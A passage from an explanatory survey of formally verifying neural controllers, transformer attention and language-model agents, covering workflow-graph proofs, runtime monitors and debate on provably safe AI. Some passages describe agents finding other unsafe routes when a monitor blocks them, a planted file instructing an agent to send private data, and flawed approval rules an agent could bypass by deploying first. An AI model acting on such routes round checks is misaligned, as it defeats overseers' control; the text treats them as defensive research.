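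Even with two state variables, the computation was large. The three-step analysis took 374 machine-hours for the convolutional version and 3,609 for the transformer.

Akinwande and colleagues returned to the 3,868 undecided cells with CLIPPER and settled 1,116 of them in 120 GPU-hours. Only 11 of these required analysing the network. From the other 1,105, the car stops in time whatever the camera shows, because it loses a little speed at every step even if the controller never brakes. The remaining 2,752 cells are still undecided.

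### Image generators in the verification competition

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks come from this work, and they suggest that the closed loop is much harder to verify than the joined network on its own. The cGAN benchmark joins a generator of road images to a discriminator that also estimates the distance to the vehicle in the image. The verifier has to prove that this estimate stays close to the distance the generator received. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which vary over small ranges. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each solved all 21 problems in 2025, proving nine and finding counterexamples for the other 12.

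The LinearizeNN benchmark uses the taxiing network itself, which has about 203,000 parameters. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had approximated this network with linear formulas, each valid in its own region, to analyse the aircraft's motion in continuous time. The benchmark tests whether the network's output stays within a given margin of each formula. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems, and the property held in 59 of them. One of the six was SobolBox, whose "verified" answers are not proofs.

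Neither benchmark includes the plant, so solving them doesn't show that the aircraft stays on the runway or that the car stops.

### Bounding the estimate instead of the image

A controller often uses the image only to estimate a few numbers, so a verifier can leave out the image and model the error in those numbers. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, replace the camera and network with a function that gives a set of possible estimates for each state. They fit the centre of the set to data by linear regression, then make the set as large as possible while keeping the system safe.

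The earlier plant x′ = x − u shows how this works. Suppose the controller sets u to half of its estimate x + e, where e is the estimation error. Then

x′ = 0.5x − 0.5e

x stays between −1 and 1 as long as the perception error is at most 2 − |x|. The error can therefore be as large as 2 when x is 0, but only 1 when x is 1. The proof covers every perception system whose errors stay within that limit, and it does not depend on pixels or weights.

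Hsieh and colleagues use sampling to check whether a particular network stays within the limit. They tested a lane-keeping car and a farm robot that follows rows of corn, both in simulation. In some conditions, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell inside the safe set, but in other parts of the state space the match was poor. The safety proof therefore applies to the abstract system, with only statistical evidence connecting it to the real network. Even a 90% match is weak support for a whole run, because if the errors were independent, the chance that ten estimates in a row all fall inside the set would be only 35%.

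Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, use probabilities from the start. They studied TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that Boeing developed for an experimental taxiing system. Its input is a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels. They divided the aircraft's position and heading into a few classes and counted the network's mistakes on 11,108 labelled images. For example, when the true heading was in class 0, the network gave class 0 for 67.5% of images, class 1 for 30.4% and class 2 for 2.1%. In the model, these frequencies replace the camera and the network. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees.

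The size of this abstraction depends on the number of classes but not on the size of the network, so it avoids the scaling problem that limited Cai and colleagues. The result is a statistical claim, even though the model checker's calculation is exact. Păsăreanu and colleagues add confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but these assume that the test images are representative and independent, and that conditions don't change after testing. The model also draws a new estimate at every step, but successive images on a real taxiway look alike, so the network may repeat the same mistake several times in a row, which is probably more dangerous than isolated errors.

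### Does the proof apply to real images?

The main objection to using a generator is that the proof covers the images it produces rather than those a real camera would capture. Cai and colleagues accept this limitation and present the method as a step beyond simulation and testing. The gap is wide in the taxiing problem, where all the training images came from a simulator and showed a single stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

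Katz and colleagues respond mainly by measuring how well the generator covers the training pictures. For each picture, they used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce. The worst match was for a picture in which the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. The measurement also exposed a bad generator that had learned to draw only the gaps between centre-line dashes. But the matches are not exact, so the proof doesn't strictly cover even the training pictures. If every real image were within some distance r of a generated one, the verifier could cover them all by also allowing pixel changes of up to size r. Katz and colleagues suggest combining pixel changes with the generator's variation but did not do so, and no finite sample can establish r for all real images.

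Another option is to derive the images from geometry instead of learning them. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) construct a mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound, and prove that the resulting reachable sets are sound for the modeled geometric changes. This removes the doubt about what a generator has learned, but it leaves out anything the geometry doesn't describe. Katz and colleagues also point out that an exact geometric mapping often doesn't exist for complicated real scenes.

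A third approach is to check the model where the system will operate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an abstraction of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from it, and then tests whether the guarantee still holds in the deployment environment. Păsăreanu and colleagues add a check during operation that accepts an image only if the network's behaviour matches rules extracted from the network beforehand. If the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and after too many rejections it stops or switches to a safe mode. The check accepted 82.1% of the test images.

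The taxiing proof doesn't need the generator to reproduce real images exactly, which weakens the objection. It uses the images only to find a range of steering angles for each cell, so it also covers a real image that the generator could never produce, provided the controller's steering angle for that image is within the range for the aircraft's current cell. Engineers could test this on labelled pictures from other runways and in other weather by counting how often the angle falls outside the range. That count would be more relevant than the pixel distance between real and generated images, because a small change in an image can have a large effect on a network's output. The result would still combine a statistical claim about the camera with a proof about everything after it.

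## Can the network inside a language-model agent be verified?

Current tools can't verify the language model inside an agent. The agent acts through text that the model writes, such as a command for a computer to run. Almost all language models are transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of ReLU networks because their layers multiply uncertain numbers together. Recent verifiers have proved properties of small transformers that classify images or sentences. A model that writes text raises further problems, which a faster verifier would not solve.

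### What attention computes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Attention heads then move information between tokens. A head computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. With d for the length of the query and key vectors, it computes its output yᵢ for token i in three steps:

sⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d
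aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₗ e^(sₗ)
yᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

The score sⱼ measures how relevant token j is to token i. The second line is the softmax function again, which here turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the third line uses these weights to average the values. The first and third lines multiply uncertain numbers by each other, whereas in a ReLU network the verifier multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights.

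### Bounding a product

If an input x lies between −1 and 1, and an attention head computes q = 2 + x and k = 2 − x, then their product, 4 − x², lies between 3 and 4. Interval arithmetic tracks only that q and k each lie between 1 and 3, so it allows any product from 1 to 9, a range eight times as wide as the true one.

Linear bounds are tighter because they keep the connection to x. When q and k both lie between 1 and 3, two planes lie above the product:

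qk ≤ 3q + k − 3
qk ≤ q + 3k − 3

In terms of x, these bounds are 5 + 2x and 5 − 2x, and each has a maximum of 7. An earlier verifier always used the first plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two planes, with weight 1 − α on the first and α on the second. Any α between 0 and 1 is sound, because a weighted average of two upper bounds is also an upper bound. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 5.

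The parameter α is the slope of a ReLU's lower line. The smaller of two bounds A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), so the verifier can relax this ReLU in the usual way and optimise its slope, as α-CROWN does. Splitting the example at x = 0 also helps, because one of the planes then gives a bound of exactly 4 in each half.

A language model contains far too many products to split them all. GPT-2 small, from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each head scores about 500,000 pairs of tokens, because a token attends only to itself and earlier ones. Each score is a sum of 64 products, so if every token can vary, the scores alone involve about 4.6 billion uncertain products.

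### Softmax and normalisation

Bounding the softmax weights separately adds error. Suppose an attention head reads two tokens whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, so each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens have a value of 10, the output is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that ignores this constraint allows outputs from 5.4 to 14.6.

Transformers also rescale each token's vector between steps. The usual method, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

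LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + b

Here g and b are learned vectors, ε is a small constant, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Changing one coordinate changes the mean and the variance, and therefore every output. The division can also magnify small changes. For example, without g, b and ε, (1.1, 1) becomes (1, −1), while (1, 1.1) becomes (−1, 1).

Researchers often avoid this problem by changing the network. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP use batch normalisation, which divides by constants after training. The standard text classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested omit the division by the standard deviation. Both changes make normalisation linear, but proofs about these networks don't apply to models with ordinary layer normalisation.

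### Which part of attention is hard?

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the product of query and key, rather than softmax alone, makes exact verification of attention hard. If the scores vary independently within known ranges and the values are fixed, a verifier can find the worst case by sorting the values. It can also do so quickly if only the keys and values vary. But if the query and a key both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always estimate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, even for heads whose scores vary only moderately.

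Ataei also presents a tighter way to bound an attention head, which tracks how the attention weights and the values vary together. Halving the size of the input change cuts the error in the bound to about a quarter. On GPT-2 small, the method gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN for every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

The method is slow, however, and it covers one head at a time. The main calculation took a median of 22 seconds for a head processing five tokens and 382 seconds for one processing 13. At 382 seconds per head, bounding all 144 heads would take about 15 hours. The results would still not bound the whole model, because each calculation starts from a separate assumption about how much that head's inputs can change.

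### What verifiers have proved

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are tiny. The two that Kaulen and colleagues describe have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and three attention heads per layer. One has two layers and splits each CIFAR-10 photograph into four patches, which it uses as tokens. The other has three layers and uses 16 patches. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

The verifier has 100 seconds per problem to prove that a photograph keeps its class when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. The benchmark has 100 problems per network. Its creators removed images that a CROWN-like method could already verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. The benchmark returned in the 2026 competition, where α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 problems, according to Ladner and colleagues' report. α,β-CROWN can split attention's nonlinear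 operations as well as ReLUs.

Verifiers can handle larger text classifiers if only one word changes. Liu and colleagues tested networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Their standard models had one to six layers, with eight heads per layer and vectors of length 512. This implies roughly 9 million weights in the six-layer model, not counting the table that turns words into vectors. They also tested TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, after training it for the same task.

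For each sentence, the experiments searched for the largest change to one word's vector that provably leaves the classification unchanged. Optimising α made little difference with one layer, but with six layers it allowed proofs of robustness to changes up to 3.6 times larger than the earlier method could handle, probably because the earlier method's bounds get looser with each layer.

The optimisation also raised the average verification time for the six-layer model trained on film reviews from 11 to 974 seconds. Even the earlier method took 190 times as long with six layers as with one. Neither method splits the problem into cases, so optimising α is the only refinement in these results.

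By comparison, Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released with open weights in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the six-layer classifier and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, as VGGNet-16 showed, but Kimi K2 also has more layers, processes more tokens and computes more uncertain products.

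### A region of vectors is not a set of sentences

Small changes are easy to define for pixels but not for words, which are discrete. A verifier can let a word's vector move anywhere within a small distance, but most vectors in that region don't correspond to any word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a region may contain few meaningful words. A proof that covers the whole region may therefore not cover any of the word's synonyms.

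For a single attention head, a verifier can use actual lists of words instead. Let hⱼ be the amount that token j's value would contribute to the output if it received all the attention. The output is then

y = Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

which exceeds a limit λ exactly when

Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0

Once the query word is fixed, each position contributes its own term to this sum, so the verifier can choose the worst word at each position separately. It does this for every possible query word and searches for the highest λ that the output can reach. Ten positions with five possible words each allow about 9.8 million sentences, but Ataei's method needs only about 225 scores between different positions. This shortcut doesn't extend to a second layer, because each vector there can depend on several words.

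In VNN-COMP's sentence-classifier benchmark, the verifier analyses only a small ReLU network with about 4,000 parameters, not the transformer that supplies its inputs. The transformer, a language model called Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, and the ReLU network classifies the vector. One version of the network recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. Each input region is a box around the vectors of a sentence's variants. The variants come from changing characters and words in the sentence and from rephrasing it with another language model.

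A proof for such a box covers the rephrasings used to build it, but a new rephrasing may fall outside the box. The box also contains vectors that no sentence produces, so some of the 647 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in 2025 may not correspond to real sentences. The benchmark paper suggests using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger language models. The proof would then cover the filter's decision on a region of vectors, but not how Sentence-BERT produces those vectors or what the larger model writes.

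### Each token becomes part of the next input

A language model runs once for every token it writes, unlike a classifier, which runs once per input. The model gives each possible next token a score, a program chooses one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Uncertainty can grow in this closed loop, as it does in a controlled aircraft. If the verifier can't establish from its bounds which of two tokens has the higher score, it has to follow both. With two possible tokens at each of 100 steps, it would have to follow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, texts.

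Many programs choose tokens at random, using softmax to set the probabilities. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so unless the program excludes unlikely tokens, every text has some chance of appearing. The verifier then cannot prove that the model never writes a certain sentence, and would have to bound the sentence's probability instead. An agent also reads web pages and the results of its commands. These play the role of the plant, but no equations describe what a web page may contain.

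### There is no formula for "harmless"

The specification for the image and text classifiers above is simply that one class keeps the highest score. A person could write a similar property for a language model, such as "the token 'delete' never has the highest score", but it would forbid deleting a file the user asked to remove as well as deleting the only copy of their work. Whether a deletion is harmful depends on the situation, and neither the scores nor the network's internal values come with a formula that separates the two cases.

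One option is to train a second network to recognise harmful text and include it in the specification. The verifier would then prove that the second network never classifies the agent's output as harmful. This property is precise, but the second network could be wrong about what is harmful, so the proof would not show that the agent is safe.

### Using knowledge of how the network works

The methods so far treat the network as a sequence of operations and do not use what it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead based proofs on an explanation of the network's mechanism. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Unlike robustness, an accuracy bound allows some wrong answers, as long as there are few.

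If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, checking every input means running the network on 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. A shorter proof can use the network's mechanism, in which the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. The proof can check how much more weight the head gives one number than another and that it copies each number correctly, then combine the results without running through every list. The limit it proves is lower because it must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

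Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter limits. The main difficulty was that the real weights differed from the explanation in small, apparently patternless ways. A proof has to allow for the worst effect of each difference, and these allowances add up. A large language model would probably have many more such differences, and researchers would first need to explain the behaviour they want to prove.

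### Letting language models write the bounding rules

Transformers and other new networks use operations for which verifiers may have no bounding rule. Experts normally write these rules by hand. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had language models write them instead:

1. A language model proposes several rules in a small programming language designed for the purpose.
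2. A program checks them for errors such as undefined variables, and another language model repairs them.
3. A checker based on the solver Z3 either proves a rule sound for all input ranges or returns a counterexample.
4. If no rule is sound, the system measures how badly each one fails on sample points. It returns the best one to the language model, together with its counterexamples, and tries again.

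One of the test functions was HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and x/6 + 0.5 in between. One proposed rule used the line x/8 + 0.5 as both the upper and the lower bound for inputs from −4 to 4. At x = 3 the line gives 0.875, but the function is 1, so the rule is unsound. GPT-5 found a sound rule without needing counterexamples, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed several rounds of feedback. According to Gu and colleagues, nobody had previously published a sound DeepPoly rule for this function.

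GPT-5's rules were tested on image classifiers without attention. For functions that already had handwritten DeepPoly rules, GPT-5's rules verified the same share of images as the handwritten ones. Results for other functions varied widely. In tests on digit classifiers, for example, the rules verified every correctly classified test image for a network with GELU activations, but only 14% for one with ELU activations.

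GPT-2 uses GELU between its attention layers. Z3 can't handle the exponential and related functions in GELU, ELU and the sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked the rules for these functions by hand. The GELU rule, as they describe it, is unsound. It assumes that GELU always increases with its input, so it takes the output range from the two ends of the input range. For inputs from −1 to −0.5, this gives outputs between −0.159 and −0.154. At −0.75, GELU is about −0.170, which is outside that range.

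The method removes much of the work of writing sound rules for piecewise linear functions, where Z3 can check the result. Functions such as GELU need a checker that can handle them, because a person can miss the same mistake as the language model. A complete set of sound rules would let a verifier run on a language model, but the bounds could still be too loose, there could be too many cases, and someone would still have to specify what to prove.

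## What can be proved about a language-model agent without analysing its network?

Researchers can prove how an agent will behave in a small, fully modelled environment by querying the language model for its action in every state the agent can reach. They can also prove that certain sequences of actions are impossible, whatever the model writes, by assuming that it may choose any action the surrounding program permits. Both kinds of proof treat the model as a black box, so they don't depend on its architecture or on bounds for attention.

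### Asking the model in every state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tested five small open models in three toy environments, each a Markov decision process. An encoder I turns a state s into a prompt, the model f answers with text, and a parser O extracts an action from the text. Together they form a policy:

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

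The verifier builds a model of the agent's behaviour as it goes:

1. It gives the model the starting state and records the action it chooses.
2. It adds every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left.
4. The model checker Storm calculates the exact probability that the agent ever reaches an unsafe state.

In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes in it. It moves in the direction it chooses about a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. In the other two environments, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a stock trader must not go bankrupt. The table shows the probability of failure in each environment. The last row gives the results for a small neural network trained for the task by reinforcement learning.

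| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | timed out |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the ice is misleading because its agent is safe only because it is stuck, like the 8-puzzle policies in an earlier section. The agent could reach only four states, with ten transitions between them, which is consistent with the model always answering "up". It starts in the top left corner, so it slides back and forth along the top edge, where there are no holes, and never reaches the goal.

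The method needs one answer from the model for each reachable state, and generating these answers takes most of the time. The largest case that finished had 691 states and took 11 minutes. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake and exceeded the five-hour limit on the stock market. Gemma 3n finished Frozen Lake in three seconds on the same computer.

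Faster hardware would help, but the verifier would still have to check every state. Policy predicate abstraction can handle a whole block of states at once because a network verifier determines what the policy does across the block. Without such an analysis, the model's answer in one state doesn't guarantee anything about its answer in the next, even if the two prompts differ by a single digit.

### What the exact probabilities assume

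These results are exact only for an agent that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Gross and colleagues ensured this by fixing the random seed, so each proof covers just one of the answers the model might have given in each state.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, show how much leaving out the other answers can matter. They studied ordinary neural policies that choose actions at random, and kept every action with a probability above zero. In a climbing game, a policy that always took its most likely action never hit a falling object. When the same policy chose at random, it was certain to hit one eventually, and the number of reachable states rose from 8,192 to 40,960.

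Applying this method to a language model requires the probability of each action, but the software Gross and colleagues used to run the models didn't provide token probabilities. For a model that reasons before acting, the verifier would also have to add up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end in the same action.

The proofs also assume that the agent has no memory. Most agents see a record of their earlier steps, so each possible record counts as a separate state. With four possible actions at each step, ten steps can produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, different records, not counting differences in the actions' results.

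The proof also requires an exact model of the environment, which can be built for a grid with known slipping probabilities but not for a web browser. The policy includes the prompt and the parser, so rewording the prompt invalidates the proof.

### Allowing every action the program permits

Most of these assumptions disappear if the verifier doesn't try to predict the model at all. Suppose an agent can read a user's private files and send messages, and the rule is "never send after reading". The program around the model has four kinds of step:

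- **Choose:** the model picks Read, Send or End.
- **Read:** the program reads a private file, then returns to Choose.
- **Send:** the program sends a message, then returns to Choose.
- **End:** the run stops.

These steps and the transitions between them form the workflow graph. The rule becomes a small automaton with the states "clean", "has read" and "violated". Reading a file changes "clean" to "has read", and sending a message changes "has read" to "violated", which is permanent.

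The verifier combines the graph and the automaton into a product, in which each state is a pair consisting of the current step and the state of the rule. There are at most 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The verifier starts from (Choose, clean), follows every transition and finds this path:

(Choose, clean) → (Read, has read) → (Choose, has read) → (Send, violated)

The design therefore fails, even if the model would never actually choose these steps. To repair it, the programmer can split Choose in two. The first version offers all three options. After a Read, the program moves to a second version that offers only Read and End. The product now has six reachable pairs:

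- (first Choose, clean)
- (Send, clean)
- (End, clean)
- (Read, has read)
- (second Choose, has read)
- (End, has read)

No path violates the rule, so the agent can't break it. This holds for any model, any prompt and any text the agent reads, including a file with hidden instructions to send its contents to a stranger. However, the agent can no longer email anyone a summary of a private file. If that is too strict, the programmer can allow messages after a person has approved them and prove that no path skips the approval.

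The proof depends on listing every tool the agent has and everything each tool can do. If the agent can search the web, it could put private data into a search query, so the rule has to treat searching as sending. An agent that can run any command could read a file and send it with a single command, which the graph would show as one harmless step. If the agent keeps notes for its next run, the automaton must not reset to "clean" when that run begins.

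### Extracting the workflow automatically

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds this kind of product for agents written in four common frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. The tool automatically extracts the workflow graph from the program and looks for structural mistakes, such as steps with no way out. To check that a person must approve a sensitive action, it deletes all the human steps from the graph and tests whether the agent can still reach the action.

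Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows with 5 to 12 steps each and deliberately included typical mistakes. The tool found structural defects in five workflows and found that ten had no human step. In one workflow, it also found a path on which a drafted email skipped human review, which ten random test runs had missed. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps. Computing time is not the obstacle here that it is for networks and closed loops, because a workflow has few steps and the verifier does not analyse the model itself.

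The paper proves that the method is sound, meaning that if the product contains no violation, no run of the workflow breaks the rule. The proof assumes that the extracted graph is correct, but the extraction relies partly on guesswork. In LangGraph, for example, the tool recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. A step that asks a person for approval under another name causes a false alarm. An automatic step called "humanize_text" would be worse, because the tool would count it as human approval and might return a false proof.

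The rules can be wrong too. One of the 15 rules in the paper is meant to ensure that someone approves a software deployment, but it only requires an approval between each deployment and the next. An agent can therefore deploy first and get approval afterwards. An agent that deploys only once needs no approval at all, because the automaton defined in the paper reaches a violation only at a second deployment.

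The tool may also report violations that can't happen. Suppose the programmer had kept a single Choose step in the earlier example but added a line of code that refuses to send once the agent has read a file. The graph would still show a transition from Choose to Send, so the tool would report the same violation, which is now spurious. A CEGAR verifier would replay the path, find the line that blocks it and add the predicate "the agent has read a file", which splits Choose in two as the programmer did by hand.

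Agentproof doesn't remove impossible paths. Xavier and colleagues leave that to future work, and they have not measured how many false alarms the tool raises. This kind of refinement could use existing software verifiers to remove paths that ordinary code blocks, but it could not remove a path that is impossible only because the model would never choose it, since that requires knowing what the model does.

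### Estimating risk from past runs

A program can also learn from experience which actions an agent is likely to take. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that does this while the agent is running. In its main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates describe whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. The monitor records 30 runs, counts how often the robot moves from each combination of predicate values to each other one, and turns the counts into probabilities. During later runs, it uses the robot's current state to calculate the chance that the robot will stay safe, and steps in if that chance is too low.

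The researchers tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the actions. The monitor intervened whenever the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90%.

| Response to a predicted risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the model and let it continue | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the run | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The monitor clearly helps, but it doesn't prove anything about the agent. The predicate abstraction in earlier sections includes every transition that can happen. ProbGuard estimates the probability of transitions missing from its data by adding 1 to the count of each transition that the rules of the environment allow. Suppose the robot left a state 30 times, always for one of two safe states, and the rules also allow a move to a third, unsafe state. The estimated risk is then (0 + 1)/(30 + 3), or about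 3%. The true risk could be zero or 10%. Even at 10%, the robot would have a 4% chance of making no unsafe move in 30 tries.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs are too few for a formal statistical guarantee. They calculate that estimating the true probability to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. An error of 0.1 is still large when the risk should be far below that. The guarantee would also assume that the three predicates capture everything relevant to the robot's next move. If the robot tends to forget the stove after an interruption, and no predicate records interruptions, more runs won't correct the estimate. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues mention abstraction refinement as a possible way to scale to more predicates, but their monitor doesn't use it yet.

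### Safe actions and finished tasks

Blocking an agent's dangerous actions may leave it safe but useless. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce agent safety. In one study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. A workflow proof would have ruled out every path that breaks the stated rule, but not the routes that the rule didn't cover.

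Dantas and colleagues identify specification as the main bottleneck. When language models translated English descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A verifier given a wrong translation can correctly prove the wrong property, as with the deployment rule above. The review rates the evidence for seven of its nine main findings as very uncertain, because each rests on one or two studies, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere.

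### Proving the code around the model

A workflow proof assumes that the program enforces the workflow. If a malicious file exploits a memory error in the code that opens it, an attacker may be able to take over the program and bypass the permission check. This code is ordinary software, so verifiers can analyse it without the difficulties that neural networks cause. The main obstacle has been that such proofs used to take experts years.

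AI has greatly reduced the work needed to verify software formally. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of the project's test programs finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

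No person could read all 180 million lines of proofs reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026), but nobody has to, because a separate program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models for this reason. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. The checker is small enough for people to verify thoroughly, so they don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

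People still have to check which property has been proved. A permission check can run without crashing and still allow the wrong tool. For the agent with private files, someone would still have to state and prove that the program never calls its sending function after it has called its reading function. The proofs also apply only to compiled code in a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux, so they don't cover the same library compiled for a different processor, or hardware faults.

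### Could a proof cover an AI's effects on the world?

Some researchers want proofs that cover much more than the software. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The agent with private files is a tiny example, with its workflow graph as the model of the world and "never send after reading" as the specification. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could write such a model and specification for a general AI system.

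In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that proofs about software can guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof covered only errors in the program, not whether the lander would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so such a proof leaves about 80% of the risk unaddressed. Self-driving cars also have no proof that they won't crash, despite the money companies have spent on making them safe.

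The AI risks people fear most are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require a precise simulation of the human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Other kinds of harm are hard even to define. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a specification that forbids false statements would not rule out misinformation.

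One reader objected that the proposals require less than this. Proving that a DNA synthesiser won't make certain known pathogens requires a list of forbidden sequences, but no simulation of the body. That property would be much easier to prove, but it wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Steve Omohundro argued for provably safe systems in a 2023 paper with Max Tegmark. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he replied that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, much as the programmer above split one step in two, and don't have to verify arbitrary systems. He said he wants to protect software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, and isn't trying to prove that a general AI behaves well. In his scheme, an untrusted AI can propose a design with a proof, and a trusted checker decides whether to accept it.

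Another commenter accepted that a program can come with a proof that it has no memory errors, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. The commenter saw no way to prove that a program won't harm some other system, because a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a remote database. A proof would need a description of every system the program might contact. The same limit applies to a language-model agent with web access. Its designers can prove which tools it may use and in what order, but not how its messages will affect the people and machines that receive them.

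Omohundro predicted in the same exchange that AI would soon produce verified software quickly and cheaply. Anthropic's results support this prediction, at least for proofs that software won't crash. They don't address Dickson's main objection, because they are proofs about software in a modelled computer, just as the lander's proofs were about its program.

The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, welcomes AI tools that write verified software but doesn't consider them a substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those who built general AI. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes changing those incentives by law. He would ban artificial general intelligence unless its makers can provide at least quantitative safety bounds, and he compares this to the rules for selling drugs. But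 the safety figures for drugs are statistical estimates from clinical trials, so the comparison is a better argument for requiring developers to measure risks than for requiring proofs.
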